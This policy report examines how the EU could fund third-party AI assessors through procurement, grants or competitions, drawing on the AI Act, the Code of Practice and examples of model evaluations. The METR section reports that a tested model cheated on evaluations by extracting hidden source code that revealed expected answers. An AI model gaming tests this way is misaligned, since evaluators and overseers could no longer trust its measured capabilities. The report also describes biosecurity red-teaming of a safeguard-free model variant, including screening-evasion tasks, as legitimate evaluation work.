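# Public funding for third-party AI assessors in the European Union: procurement, grants and competitions

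## What is third-party AI assessment, and who provides it today?

In third-party AI assessment, an organisation independent of an AI developer examines the developer's model or risk management. Any organisation that does this work is an assessor, whether it is a charity with forty staff or a division of a large consulting firm. Some assessors test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Others read internal documents and question staff to judge whether the developer's safety procedures work.

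The EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of the most capable general models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Providers are the companies that develop these models and place them on the EU market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces these duties. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers can show that they comply, in part by bringing in outside evaluators. Few organisations can evaluate these models. Most of them are small, and the best-known are American or British.

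### One engagement from start to finish

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for capabilities relevant to biological weapons, had already examined the model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a fair idea of what an assessor does and delivers.

The work starts with deciding what to test, on which versions of the model, and for how long. SecureBio chose its own methods, and OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance. Time is harder to negotiate. For a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio agreed to five business days, narrowed its assessment, and then got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions that several assessors have adopted, states that an independent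 evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

Ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol face two safeguards: filters that block hazardous queries, and refusals that the model learned in training. OpenAI switched off the filters for SecureBio and also supplied a "railfree" variant without the learned refusals. Without such access, a tester would mostly learn how often the model declines to answer, and very little about what someone who got past the safeguards could do with it.

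SecureBio ran three kinds of test. The first measured knowledge with four sets of difficult questions. The model outscored every PhD-level expert in the comparison on all four sets, and every previously tested model on three. The second gave the model long tasks. One task was to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them, and the model recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. Another was to design genetic sequences that evade DNA manufacturers' screening software. The railfree variant reliably found a known method, though one that a criminal would find inconvenient in practice, while the version with safeguards refused the task. In the third kind of test, SecureBio's own virologists and molecular biologists questioned the railfree variant by hand. They judged that it gave experts meaningful help on work with both peaceful and harmful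 uses, but that it still needed a human's judgement.

SecureBio reviewed the model's safeguards after the limited release, using benign, ambiguous and high-risk biological prompts. The model answered 99% of the benign prompts correctly and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best systems refuse over 90%. A provider has little reason to publicise a low refusal rate, which is a reasonable argument for having a third party measure it.

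The last step is the report, which SecureBio published on its own website. Under its standing terms, SecureBio shows a draft to the developer, who may point out confidential business information but may not remove unfavourable findings.

Terms differ between assessors, even for the same model. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Its non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI's communications and legal teams the right to review and approve its write-up. METR (2026) understood informally that the review was only about confidentiality, and did not change its conclusions because of it. It added that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion based on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

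METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol also show that a public body funding an assessment pays for the assessor's judgement as much as for a number. METR's main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours (with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400) if the cheated attempts are excluded. METR considered none of these figures robust and relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

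### From testing a model to reviewing a company

Pre-release tests don't cover what a company does with its models internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what METR could disclose, and then published a joint assessment that none of the four could veto. In exchange, any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its information.

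In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want to make such exercises a regular practice. They define auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They set out four levels of assurance, from level one, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company chooses to supply, to level four, where the auditor can rule out serious deception. They place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

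A newer arrangement is embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's models, staff and documents over an extended period. Anthropic announced the first such partnership in September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that they get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Goodfire's findings go primarily to OpenAI's own researchers, and he thought its part looked a lot like contract work. This criticism is reasonable and applies beyond Goodfire. It is useful for an outside firm to help a developer improve its model, but the public learns only what the firm and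 the developer publish.

### Three kinds of supplier

External evaluators do all of the work described above. The Code of Practice uses this term for assessors that test general-purpose models for systemic risk. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for governments to license such organisations, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Notified bodies are organisations that EU member states designate to check products against EU law before sale. They have certified medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment for decades. The AI Act extends this role to some high-risk AI systems, such as AI in products that already need a certificate, but gives them no role in testing general-purpose models. Notified bodies work from requirements in legislation, which standards bodies have usually turned into detailed technical specifications. SecureBio, by contrast,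 had to design its own tests and decide what score would be worrying.

The third group, general AI assurance firms, sells to companies that build or use AI of any kind. Their services include bias audits, monitoring software, advice and certification of management systems. The best-known certificate is awarded under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) points out that this certificate covers an organisation's governance processes and documentation, not the behaviour of any deployed system. A firm that can award it may have no staff who could design a test of a model's virology skills.

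Some firms work across these categories. The Accenture team at Anthropic comes from Faculty, a specialist AI business that Accenture owns, and a certifier could in principle hire virologists. Still, a government that wants more external evaluators should not assume that its many certifiers and consultants already fill that role.

### Who pays

Philanthropy funds much of the non-profit side of AI assessment. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. This comparison somewhat overstates the growth, because commitments may be paid out over several years and the 2024 figure covers only one. The increase is still large, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR lists foundations, wealthy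 individuals, pooled charitable funds and the British government's AI Security Institute among its donors. It accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses a lot of free computing on their models.

Private investors will fund some assessors, such as Vals AI, a start-up that mainly measures how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. Large companies have a commercial reason to want the results, which they use to decide which model to build on. Vals grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026, its chief executive Rayan Krishnan told CNBC. Krishnan (2026), in *Series A*, announced a $40 million funding round that valued the company at $400 million, and said revenue was eight times that of all of 2025, without giving the sum. Vals has also begun to publish benchmarks for cyber and other frontier risks, but its success so far is only weak evidence that investors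 would back a company whose sole product was a test for bioweapons risk, because it is much harder to name a customer for that test.

Providers pay for some assessments. Anthropic funds Accenture's embedded team directly, while SecureBio asks for its costs in some engagements and charges nothing in others. Payment by the company under examination creates a conflict of interest, and Anthropic itself wrote that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and that the money should in the long run come from pooled or government sources. Notified bodies do have a settled system, in which the manufacturer pays the fee. Assurance firms, too, are mostly paid by the companies that hire them.

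Governments have so far been the smallest source of funding for third-party assessors, but the EU has begun to pay for their work. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. SecureBio belongs to a consortium, led by the research non-profit FAR.AI, that won one part of a Commission tender and will supply biological tests over three years.

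### Why the market-size figures mislead

The British government counted 524 firms that supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024. A market study from the same year projected a global market of $276 billion by 2030. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite both figures but warn that projections vary widely with definitions.

Of the 524 British firms, only 84 specialised in AI assurance; the other 440 supplied it alongside other business. Together, the 524 firms employed over 12,500 people and generated about £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly a firm's sales minus what it buys from others. The global study put the world market for 2023 at $1.63 billion. At about $1.28 to the pound, the British firms alone would account for nearly four fifths of that, which is implausibly high, so the two studies must be counting different things.

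The forecasts are even further apart. The market would have to more than double every year for seven years to grow from $1.63 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. The British government expected its domestic market to pass £6.5 billion by 2035, growth of about 18% a year.

External evaluators make up very little of either figure. There are a few dozen of them worldwide, so they can be only a small fraction of the 524 firms in one country, and METR's $71 million is about one four-thousandth of $276 billion. The figures are therefore not evidence that the market for assessing the most capable models is booming and needs no help, or that a small subsidy would buy a share of an enormous industry.

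### The proposal

The $276 billion figure also appears in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), the paper that put public funding for assessors on the EU's agenda in its present form. The European think tank interface published this position statement in March 2025, while the Code of Practice was in its third draft and industry was resisting mandatory outside assessment. Soder and Oueslati argued that the EU already requires independent checks on syringes and boilers and could hardly exempt the most powerful AI models. They expected smaller companies to gain most, because a start-up that builds on someone else's model cannot force a large provider to prove that the model is sound, and a small provider cannot afford to employ its own experts in cybersecurity and disinformation.

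They made three recommendations. The Code should require third-party assessment unless a four-week search finds no qualified assessor. The AI Office should accredit assessors so that providers can trust them with sensitive information. The AI Office and the member states should support the creation of an assessment market "through competitions, grants, and funding", and explore building up their own government testing bodies.

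The third recommendation is short but important, because the first depends on it. If providers may skip the assessment whenever they find no qualified assessor, a shortage of assessors leaves the duty without effect, and funding new assessors also gives it effect. Soder and Oueslati did not say how much to spend or which instrument should pay for what. "Funding" can include ordinary government contracts, so there are three instruments to compare: procurement, grants and competitions.

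In procurement, a public body buys a defined service under contract and owns or uses the result. A grant covers part or all of the cost of a project that the recipient proposes and carries out. A competition pays for the best or first result against a published target, regardless of how much effort the winner put in.

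## How much demand for assessors does EU law create?

Public funding for assessors makes most sense if paying customers will follow, and EU law will create few of them for external evaluators. A rough estimate, worked out below, is about 40 engagements a year from perhaps seven companies, and a company that cannot appoint a suitable evaluator may go without one. The rules for high-risk AI systems also create customers, but mostly for notified bodies, and those rules will now not apply until December 2027.

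### From the AI Act to the evaluator's report

Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce the risks. It doesn't mention outside evaluators. They appear only in recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which lists independent external testing as an option alongside internal testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* goes further, citing Article 55 when it calls the involvement of external evaluators a "key element" of dealing with systemic risk.

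The explicit duty to use outside assessors comes from the safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). A provider that doesn't sign the code must still satisfy Article 55, but it can propose its own way of doing so, and the article doesn't require it to hire an assessor.

Signatories must run their own model evaluations, which must be at least state of the art. Appendix 3.5 of the chapter also requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to evaluate the model for each systemic risk. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Because the duty applies to each risk separately, one model can need several specialists. For example, SecureBio's virologists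 would be of little use in assessing whether a developer might lose control of its AI agents.

The evaluators must get adequate access, information, computing power and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods, and the AEF-1 standard uses the same figure. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, a fifth of that. Access can include the model's internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate", which leaves a lot to negotiation.

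Before placing a model on the market, a provider must send the AI Office a Model Report, which under Measure 7.4 includes any available reports from external evaluators. The provider must also explain what access the evaluators had, and whether and how their input affected its decision to go ahead. However, the provider hands over the evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations permit, so a non-disclosure agreement like the one METR signed for GPT-5.6 Sol could limit what the AI Office receives, at least until it makes a formal demand.

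The chapter creates two further kinds of work. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. This access is valuable to researchers, but someone else has to pay the evaluators' salaries. Signatories must also obtain outside reviews of their security if their own expertise is inadequate. Those contracts would mostly suit cybersecurity firms, and the largest providers can probably argue that theirs is sufficient.

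### The two exemptions

A signatory may skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is that "the model is a similarly safe or safer model pursuant to Appendix 2.2". The comparison is with a "safe reference model". This can be a model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, whether or not outsiders had ever tested it, or one that has since gone through the full risk assessment. Three conditions apply:

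- The provider doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

This exemption is sensible, and it will take many releases out of the count. A cheaper version of an existing flagship should usually qualify, but a model that sets records should not. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every earlier model on three of SecureBio's four sets of biology questions, so it would be hard to call it similarly safe for biological risk. Companies some way behind the leaders benefit less than one might expect, because they can't just claim to be no more dangerous than a rival's closed model.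 The Code requires good visibility into the reference model, which it presumes for a provider's own models and for models where the provider has the parameters and everything else it would need for a full risk assessment.

The second exemption covers signatories that "fail to appoint adequately qualified independent external evaluators". They must have started looking early, for example by keeping a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators they identified. They must also account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, but they may still release the model.

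Suppose a provider wants to release a model in October and opens a public call in August for someone to test it for bioweapons risk. Three organisations have the necessary biologists, but one is busy with a rival's model, another lacks the required information security, and the third has no free staff until November. After 20 business days the provider has appointed nobody. It notes the extra uncertainty in its reasoning, still concludes that the risks are acceptable, and releases the model in compliance with the Code. This will happen more often if there are fewer evaluators. Each time, a young assessor misses out on income that could have paid for more staff, which helps prolong the shortage.

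The wording offers some protection. The 20-day call is only an example, so the AI Office could still find that a provider searched too late or half-heartedly. The provider must also justify in detail, in its Model Report, why the risks are acceptable, which ought to be harder without outside evidence. But the exemption depends on a failure to *appoint* an evaluator, which is broader than a failure to find one. If every qualified evaluator declines because the provider offers too little time, the provider has appointed nobody, and it is unclear whether the AI Office would accept that as an excuse. Small and mid-sized signatories may ask the AI Office for "support or resources" to meet the duty, an early sign that public money might fill the gap.

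### How the wording changed

The first draft of the Code, from late 2024, was vaguer and broader. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, it called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as one possible tester alongside third parties. The final Appendix 3.5 omits this option. The AI Office can still test models under its own powers, but signatories must bring in outside evaluators.

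According to Soder and Oueslati, outside assessment was arguably the most contentious measure in the Code by the third draft, in March 2025. They acknowledged that the technology is sensitive and the field of assessors young. But they answered the complaint that the duty would stifle innovation by pointing out that the EU's Digital Services Act already subjects very large online platforms to yearly outside scrutiny despite similar difficulties, and that an assessment costs very little compared with the millions or billions that big providers spend on training. The cost argument is convincing for the largest companies. The youth of the field is a harder problem, as Soder and Oueslati conceded when they defended their own proposed exemption as an allowance for it.

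The Code is softer than what Soder and Oueslati proposed. It keeps their four-week search, as 20 business days, but only as an example of a decent search. Its wording, "fail to appoint", is also broader than their "no qualified assessor can be found", and it separately exempts similarly safe models. Soder and Oueslati wanted the default duty partly so that new evaluators could enter the market with some certainty of finding work, and the Code provides less certainty than they wanted.

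### The first checks

The demand this duty creates for assessors also depends on enforcement. The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. A provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its global annual turnover. The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself, demand corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

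These requests give providers a reason to hire an evaluator, or at least to document their search for one. Customers that build a general-purpose model into their own products may also complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the rules, and a well-supported complaint can lead to a formal request.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, is sceptical about how much such powers can achieve. She argues that providers still largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, so the AI Office enforces definitions it has little power over. This is becoming less true for external evaluators, because the AI Office has begun to define who counts as one.

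### Who is a qualified evaluator?

The Code sets three requirements for evaluators. They must have significant expertise in the risk concerned and skill and experience in model evaluation, they must have appropriate information security, and they must have agreed to protect commercial secrets if they need access to them. The experience requirement is awkward for new firms, which can only gain experience by doing evaluations and so may have to hire people who already have it. The Code's indicative qualifications for evaluation team members are easier to meet, and include a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in the field.

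The evaluator must also be independent, meaning free of financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. An occasional fee hardly amounts to dependence, but an assessor that earned most of its income from one provider would find it much harder to qualify as independent.

The AI Office has been gathering opinions on such questions for two years. According to the European Commission, more than 70 organisations took part in a workshop in December 2024, and the discussion there shaped a Network of Evaluators. Participants in a second workshop, in April 2025, reviewed one another's model evaluations. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that these reviews were to inform secondary legislation on how to conduct evaluations under the AI Act. The organisations at the first workshop may not all be qualified suppliers,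 since attending a workshop is much easier than testing a frontier model.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in early July, promised criteria for third-party evaluators under the Code. It said that most leading evaluators are outside the EU and that some of the expertise and infrastructure is urgently needed inside it. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) had already invited experts to a workshop on the subject, to be selected for their record of high-quality evaluations or influential writing about them. The AI Office picked 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended online on 15 July.

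At the workshop, the AI Office presented a proposal for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. When the European Commission published the workshop report on 21 October, it said that under the proposal evaluators should know the subject, be able to evaluate systemic risks, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Feedback was positive overall, with some questions and concerns. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The report gives the AI Office's current views, which may change as the field develops.

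A score is useful even without the accreditation scheme that Soder and Oueslati wanted, because founders and investors can see from it what an assessor must be able to prove. But the standard matters a lot when the exemption depends on whether "adequately qualified" evaluators are available. If the AI Office sets a high standard, fewer organisations will meet it and more providers will be able to claim that they couldn't appoint anyone, while a low standard would let providers pick an undemanding evaluator. A high standard works only if enough assessors can meet it, which is probably the best argument for building up assessors while writing the criteria.

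Scientific limits make the standard harder to set. Under the Code, evaluations should have external validity, meaning that their results indicate how the model behaves outside the test. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that this is very difficult to ensure. An assessor could meet every formal requirement and still run evaluations that lack external validity.

The July workshop also left out the independent experts whom the Commission itself may appoint to evaluate models under Article 92. An assessor that scores well under the Code may therefore have to meet separate criteria before it can do that work.

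### From single tests to embedded teams

On 27 November 2026 the AI Office invited experts to another online workshop, planned for January 2027, this time on embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* raises questions that would determine how much such an assessment costs:

- whether embedded evaluators need qualifications beyond the baseline from July, and who could grade them
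- whether they should see internal-only models, training data, monitoring systems and incident records
- whether they should stay continuously, for a fixed term or come back periodically
- what they may publish, and on what grounds a provider may redact or delay it

Rotation of individual evaluators and cooling-off periods are also possible topics. Applicants had to propose how to conduct embedded evaluations, and the AI Office planned to combine the proposals into a discussion document.

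The workshop creates no legal duty, but it could still affect demand, because the Code requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and the workshop is about the state of the art in embedded evaluation. If the AI Office concluded that a serious assessment of loss-of-control risk now needs people inside the company, it could argue that the Code as written already requires this. Providers would surely dispute that. Governments may also want to do some of the work themselves. Martino Lena mentions that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies, which could add to the work of private assessors or replace some of it.

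### Counting the customers

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code at the beginning of August 2026, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Most of these 22 companies won't be customers for assessors, because that chapter matters only to what the Commission calls a "small number" of providers of the most advanced models. Many of the signatories are smaller firms, such as Pleias and LINAGORA, that are unlikely to have such a model. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) also assumed that there would be few such models and few providers, and added that information from the AI Office seemed to confirm this.

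OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are fairly safe to assume as customers. A statement on the final chapter, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gave models from the first three as examples of those covered. xAI signed only this chapter, which it would have had little reason to do unless it expected to fall under it. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI are plausible additions, which would bring the total to seven.

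The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with the practice of eight companies. Four of them (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Article 55 also applies to these four if they offer models with systemic risk in the EU, and they might choose outside evaluation as part of their own way of complying. Adding them and one newcomer gives a high case of 12 developers.

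The number of engagements also depends on assumptions about how many models each provider releases a year that don't count as similarly safe, and how many separate engagements each model needs. Two models a year seems a fair middle value, since OpenAI alone had outsiders test two major models in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Two to four engagements per model is reasonable, because there are four listed risks and some assessors can cover more than one. The staffing figures in the table are based on four people working on each engagement for 20 business days, and a full-time employee working 220 days a year.

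| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers that buy evaluations | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Non-exempt models per provider per year | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Engagements per model | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Engagements per year** | **8** | **42** | **144** |
| Full-time staff needed to run the tests | 3 | 15 | 52 |

These are rough guesses. Even the high case, which assumes everything turns out in the assessors' favour, would require only about as many people as METR employs today. The staff figures leave out the design of new tests, research, management and idle time between releases, so the real need could easily be several times higher, but the industry would still be small.

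Embedded evaluation could increase demand more than a few extra signatories would. Apollo's team at OpenAI, six people for four months, amounts to two person-years of work, or between five and six ordinary engagements as defined above. If all seven providers in the middle case hosted a team of that size all year, they would need 42 evaluators, nearly three times the 15 in the table.

European assessors can't count on getting this work. The Code's qualification requirements include no rule on where an evaluator is based, so a new firm in Paris or Tallinn would compete with METR, SecureBio and Apollo, which already know the providers, for some 40 engagements a year. The Commission plans an EU evaluation capacity for 2027, but providers could still choose someone else.

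### High-risk systems

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems create a separate demand for assessors. A system can be high-risk in two ways. In the first, the AI is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs third-party certification under EU product law, as many medical devices do. A notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the same procedure.

The second way is through use in one of eight sensitive areas, including education, recruitment, access to credit, policing and border control. In seven of the eight, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body, so software that ranks job applicants, for example, creates no compulsory work for an outside assessor. The exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where the provider must use a notified body unless it has fully applied recognised technical standards that cover the requirements.

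The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act, also postponed the duties for the sensitive uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Any assessor that hired for the original dates must wait 16 or 12 months longer for customers that are legally required to get an assessment.

### Demand from outside the EU

American demand is also growing, though so far it depends mostly on promises. At the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document of voluntary steps. NPR reported that one step is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the companies' safety practices. Two of the companies, Meta and Nvidia, were not on the Commission's list of signatories in August. Assessing safety practices is more like METR's review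 of four companies than SecureBio's laboratory-style tests, so it needs different staff from those tests.

Some American states are going beyond pledges. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has opted for a registry of auditors. The Illinois requirement matters more for demand, because a registry helps customers find an auditor but doesn't by itself oblige them to hire one.

American demand can't simply be added to the European total, because developers often release the same model in both markets and one good evaluation can serve both. Where separate evaluations are needed, the extra work will fall on the same few dozen organisations, most of them American or British. European assessors could take jobs that these organisations turn down, if such assessors exist by then. If they don't, providers will find it easier to show that they looked for an evaluator and couldn't appoint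 one.

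## Why might too few assessors enter without public money?

Too few assessors may enter because an assessment can be worth far more to the public than to the provider that pays for it. If SecureBio finds that a new model would help someone make a pathogen, the main beneficiaries are the people who would otherwise have fallen ill, who are not SecureBio's customers. The provider has its release delayed and perhaps gets some bad press, so it will tend to buy fewer and shallower assessments than the public would want. The market is also small, and about 40 engagements a year can support only a few assessors, but that alone does not justify public funding.

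Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, sees the same gap across AI assurance. According to its *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, demand doesn't reflect the value of independent assurance, and depends on regulation, liability or market expectations.

This is an argument for somebody to require or pay for more assessments, but it doesn't show that too few assessors would enter once somebody did. Whether enough would enter depends on several obstacles, and public money helps with some of them much more than with others.

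### Costs that come before customers

An external evaluator has to spend a lot before it can sell anything. It needs staff who understand both AI and a field such as virology, and security good enough for a provider to trust it with an unreleased model. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), British assurance firms already struggle to find employees with the full range of skills. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the American Center for Democracy and Technology. Interviewees thought the work required technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, and generally agreed that one person is unlikely to have deep expertise in all three, so even a small firm needs a team.

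An assessor can't recover much of its start-up spending if customers don't come. It can sublet an office and stop renting computers, but a year spent designing a test for loss-of-control risk is worth little if nobody orders it. The size of these costs alone doesn't prove that a market has failed, since investors regularly finance expensive ventures.

A newcomer can avoid some of the costs. Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialists work as subcontractors under a lead auditor. Five biologists could then start a firm without also employing lawyers and security engineers. Brundage and colleagues also see academic researchers, including doctoral students, as a large pool of talent that could help the field grow quickly, and a grant can pay for their training. But if only a few dozen people in Europe can do the work this year, extra money will mostly raise their salaries or move them between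 employers.

Liability is harder to subsidise. A developer could sue over a good-faith finding that hurt its share price, and the damages could far exceed the assessor's fee. Brundage and colleagues worry that assessors will turn down the riskiest systems, which most need examining. They propose limited legal protection for assessors that follow established best practice. Because one lawsuit could use up a grant, this protection would probably do more than a grant, and it would cost the public budget very little.

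### Waiting for the rules

Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* reports that 52% of attendees at a workshop Partnership on AI co-hosted in Glasgow named low demand as one of the biggest gaps in AI assurance. Legislation was the remedy they most often found promising, chosen by 46% of 76 respondents, ahead of registers of AI uses and incident reporting at 41%. People who attend assurance workshops probably want more assurance, so the poll is weak evidence of how much society needs and better evidence of what practitioners think deters their customers.

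Pratt lists unclear regulatory expectations among the causes of weak demand, along with poor awareness of AI's risks and of what assurance can offer. In *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, Wahl (2026) describes many organisations as waiting for the rules to become settled before they spend. He works for Armilla, which sells AI liability insurance and has an interest in companies taking that risk seriously, but his account agrees with Pratt's.

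Most of this concerns businesses that use AI, such as a bank buying a chatbot. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives some of them a good reason to wait. This reasoning applies less well to external evaluators, because the Code's duty is already in force and OpenAI already knows that bioweapons are dangerous. A new evaluator faces other uncertainties, mainly how strictly the AI Office will read the Code's exemptions and whether any provider will choose a newcomer over METR.

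Weak demand is also a reason against some subsidies. Groves and colleagues note that demand for third-party assurance has lagged behind supply. If general assurance firms already lack customers, they need buyers or a law that creates buyers, and paying for more such firms would make the shortage of customers worse.

### One firm's decision

The effect of uncertain demand is easier to see with numbers. The following ones are purely illustrative. An assessor must spend €3 million now. Demand begins in T years with probability p, and then yields a margin of €1.2 million at the end of each of five years. If demand doesn't begin, the firm earns nothing. It discounts future money at 10% a year, which makes five yearly payments of €1 worth about €3.79 at the moment demand begins. The expected present value of the margins is therefore

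p × €1.2 million × 3.79 ÷ 1.1^T

With p = 0.6 and T = 1, this comes to about €2.48 million, which is €0.52 million less than the firm must spend. With T = 3, it falls to €2.05 million, and the shortfall grows to €0.95 million.

| Chance of demand (p) | Years until it begins (T) | Expected value of margins (€ million) | After the €3 million cost (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 2.05 | −0.95 |
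| 0.6 | 1 | 2.48 | −0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.73 | −0.27 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2.56 | −0.44 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 3.10 | +0.10 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.42 | +0.42 |

A subsidy of €0.52 million would close the gap if demand is one year away, rising to €0.95 million if it is three. A government could instead make demand more likely. The firm breaks even when that probability, p, reaches about 0.73 with a one-year wait, or 0.88 with a three-year wait.

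Bringing the date of demand forward makes entry profitable only if demand is also fairly likely. At p = 0.6, moving demand from three years away to one is worth €0.43 million to the firm, but the firm would lose money even if demand began today. At p = 0.75, the same two-year change turns a loss of €0.44 million into a gain of €0.10 million.

The firm could also wait a year and spend its €3 million only if demand has begun, missing the first year's margin while it hires. Its expected gain would then be about €0.25 million, compared with an expected loss of €0.52 million from entering now. A subsidy would have to cover both amounts, about €0.77 million in total, to make the firm enter now. Waiting is sensible for each firm, but if they all wait, the first providers to look for an evaluator won't find a new one.

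### A few powerful customers

The model uses a steady margin, which is optimistic because perhaps seven providers buy nearly all the evaluations. Once an assessor has spent its €3 million, those providers can bargain harder because they know it has few other buyers. Even if demand in three years were certain, a cut in the margin from €1.2 million to €1.05 million would be enough to eliminate the assessor's gain.

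Other professions limit how much an auditor may depend on one client. Brundage and colleagues give 10% or 15% of annual fees as typical benchmarks and doubt that frontier AI auditors could meet them. Even an assessor with all seven providers as equal customers would earn 14% of its fees from each, and a newcomer might have only two customers. An assessor can get below the benchmark by selling other services to other companies, but this work may draw its best people away from frontier models.

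Confidential, individually negotiated contracts further weaken a newcomer's bargaining position, because it can't see what access or fee a rival obtained. Published standard terms would help and cost almost nothing. Public money can also help, because a government that buys assessments is another customer, with different interests from the providers'.

Assessors should be able to insist on a decent fee and enough time when they are scarce, but the Code weakens their bargaining position by exempting providers that fail to appoint an assessor.

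### Judging quality and copying methods

Customers won't pay extra for good work that they can't recognise. The UK government considers it unclear how good the assurance services on the British market are, and found that no body accredited by the national accreditation service issues certificates of competence in AI assurance. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A firm that spends two months on a careful assessment can therefore lose business to a firm that does a poor one in a week.

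Certificates may not solve the problem, because their value can also be hard to judge. One practitioner interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real capability, and that it is hard to tell which are which. Another complained that a company can satisfy some criteria of ISO/IEC 42001 with either a tiny or an enormous effort.

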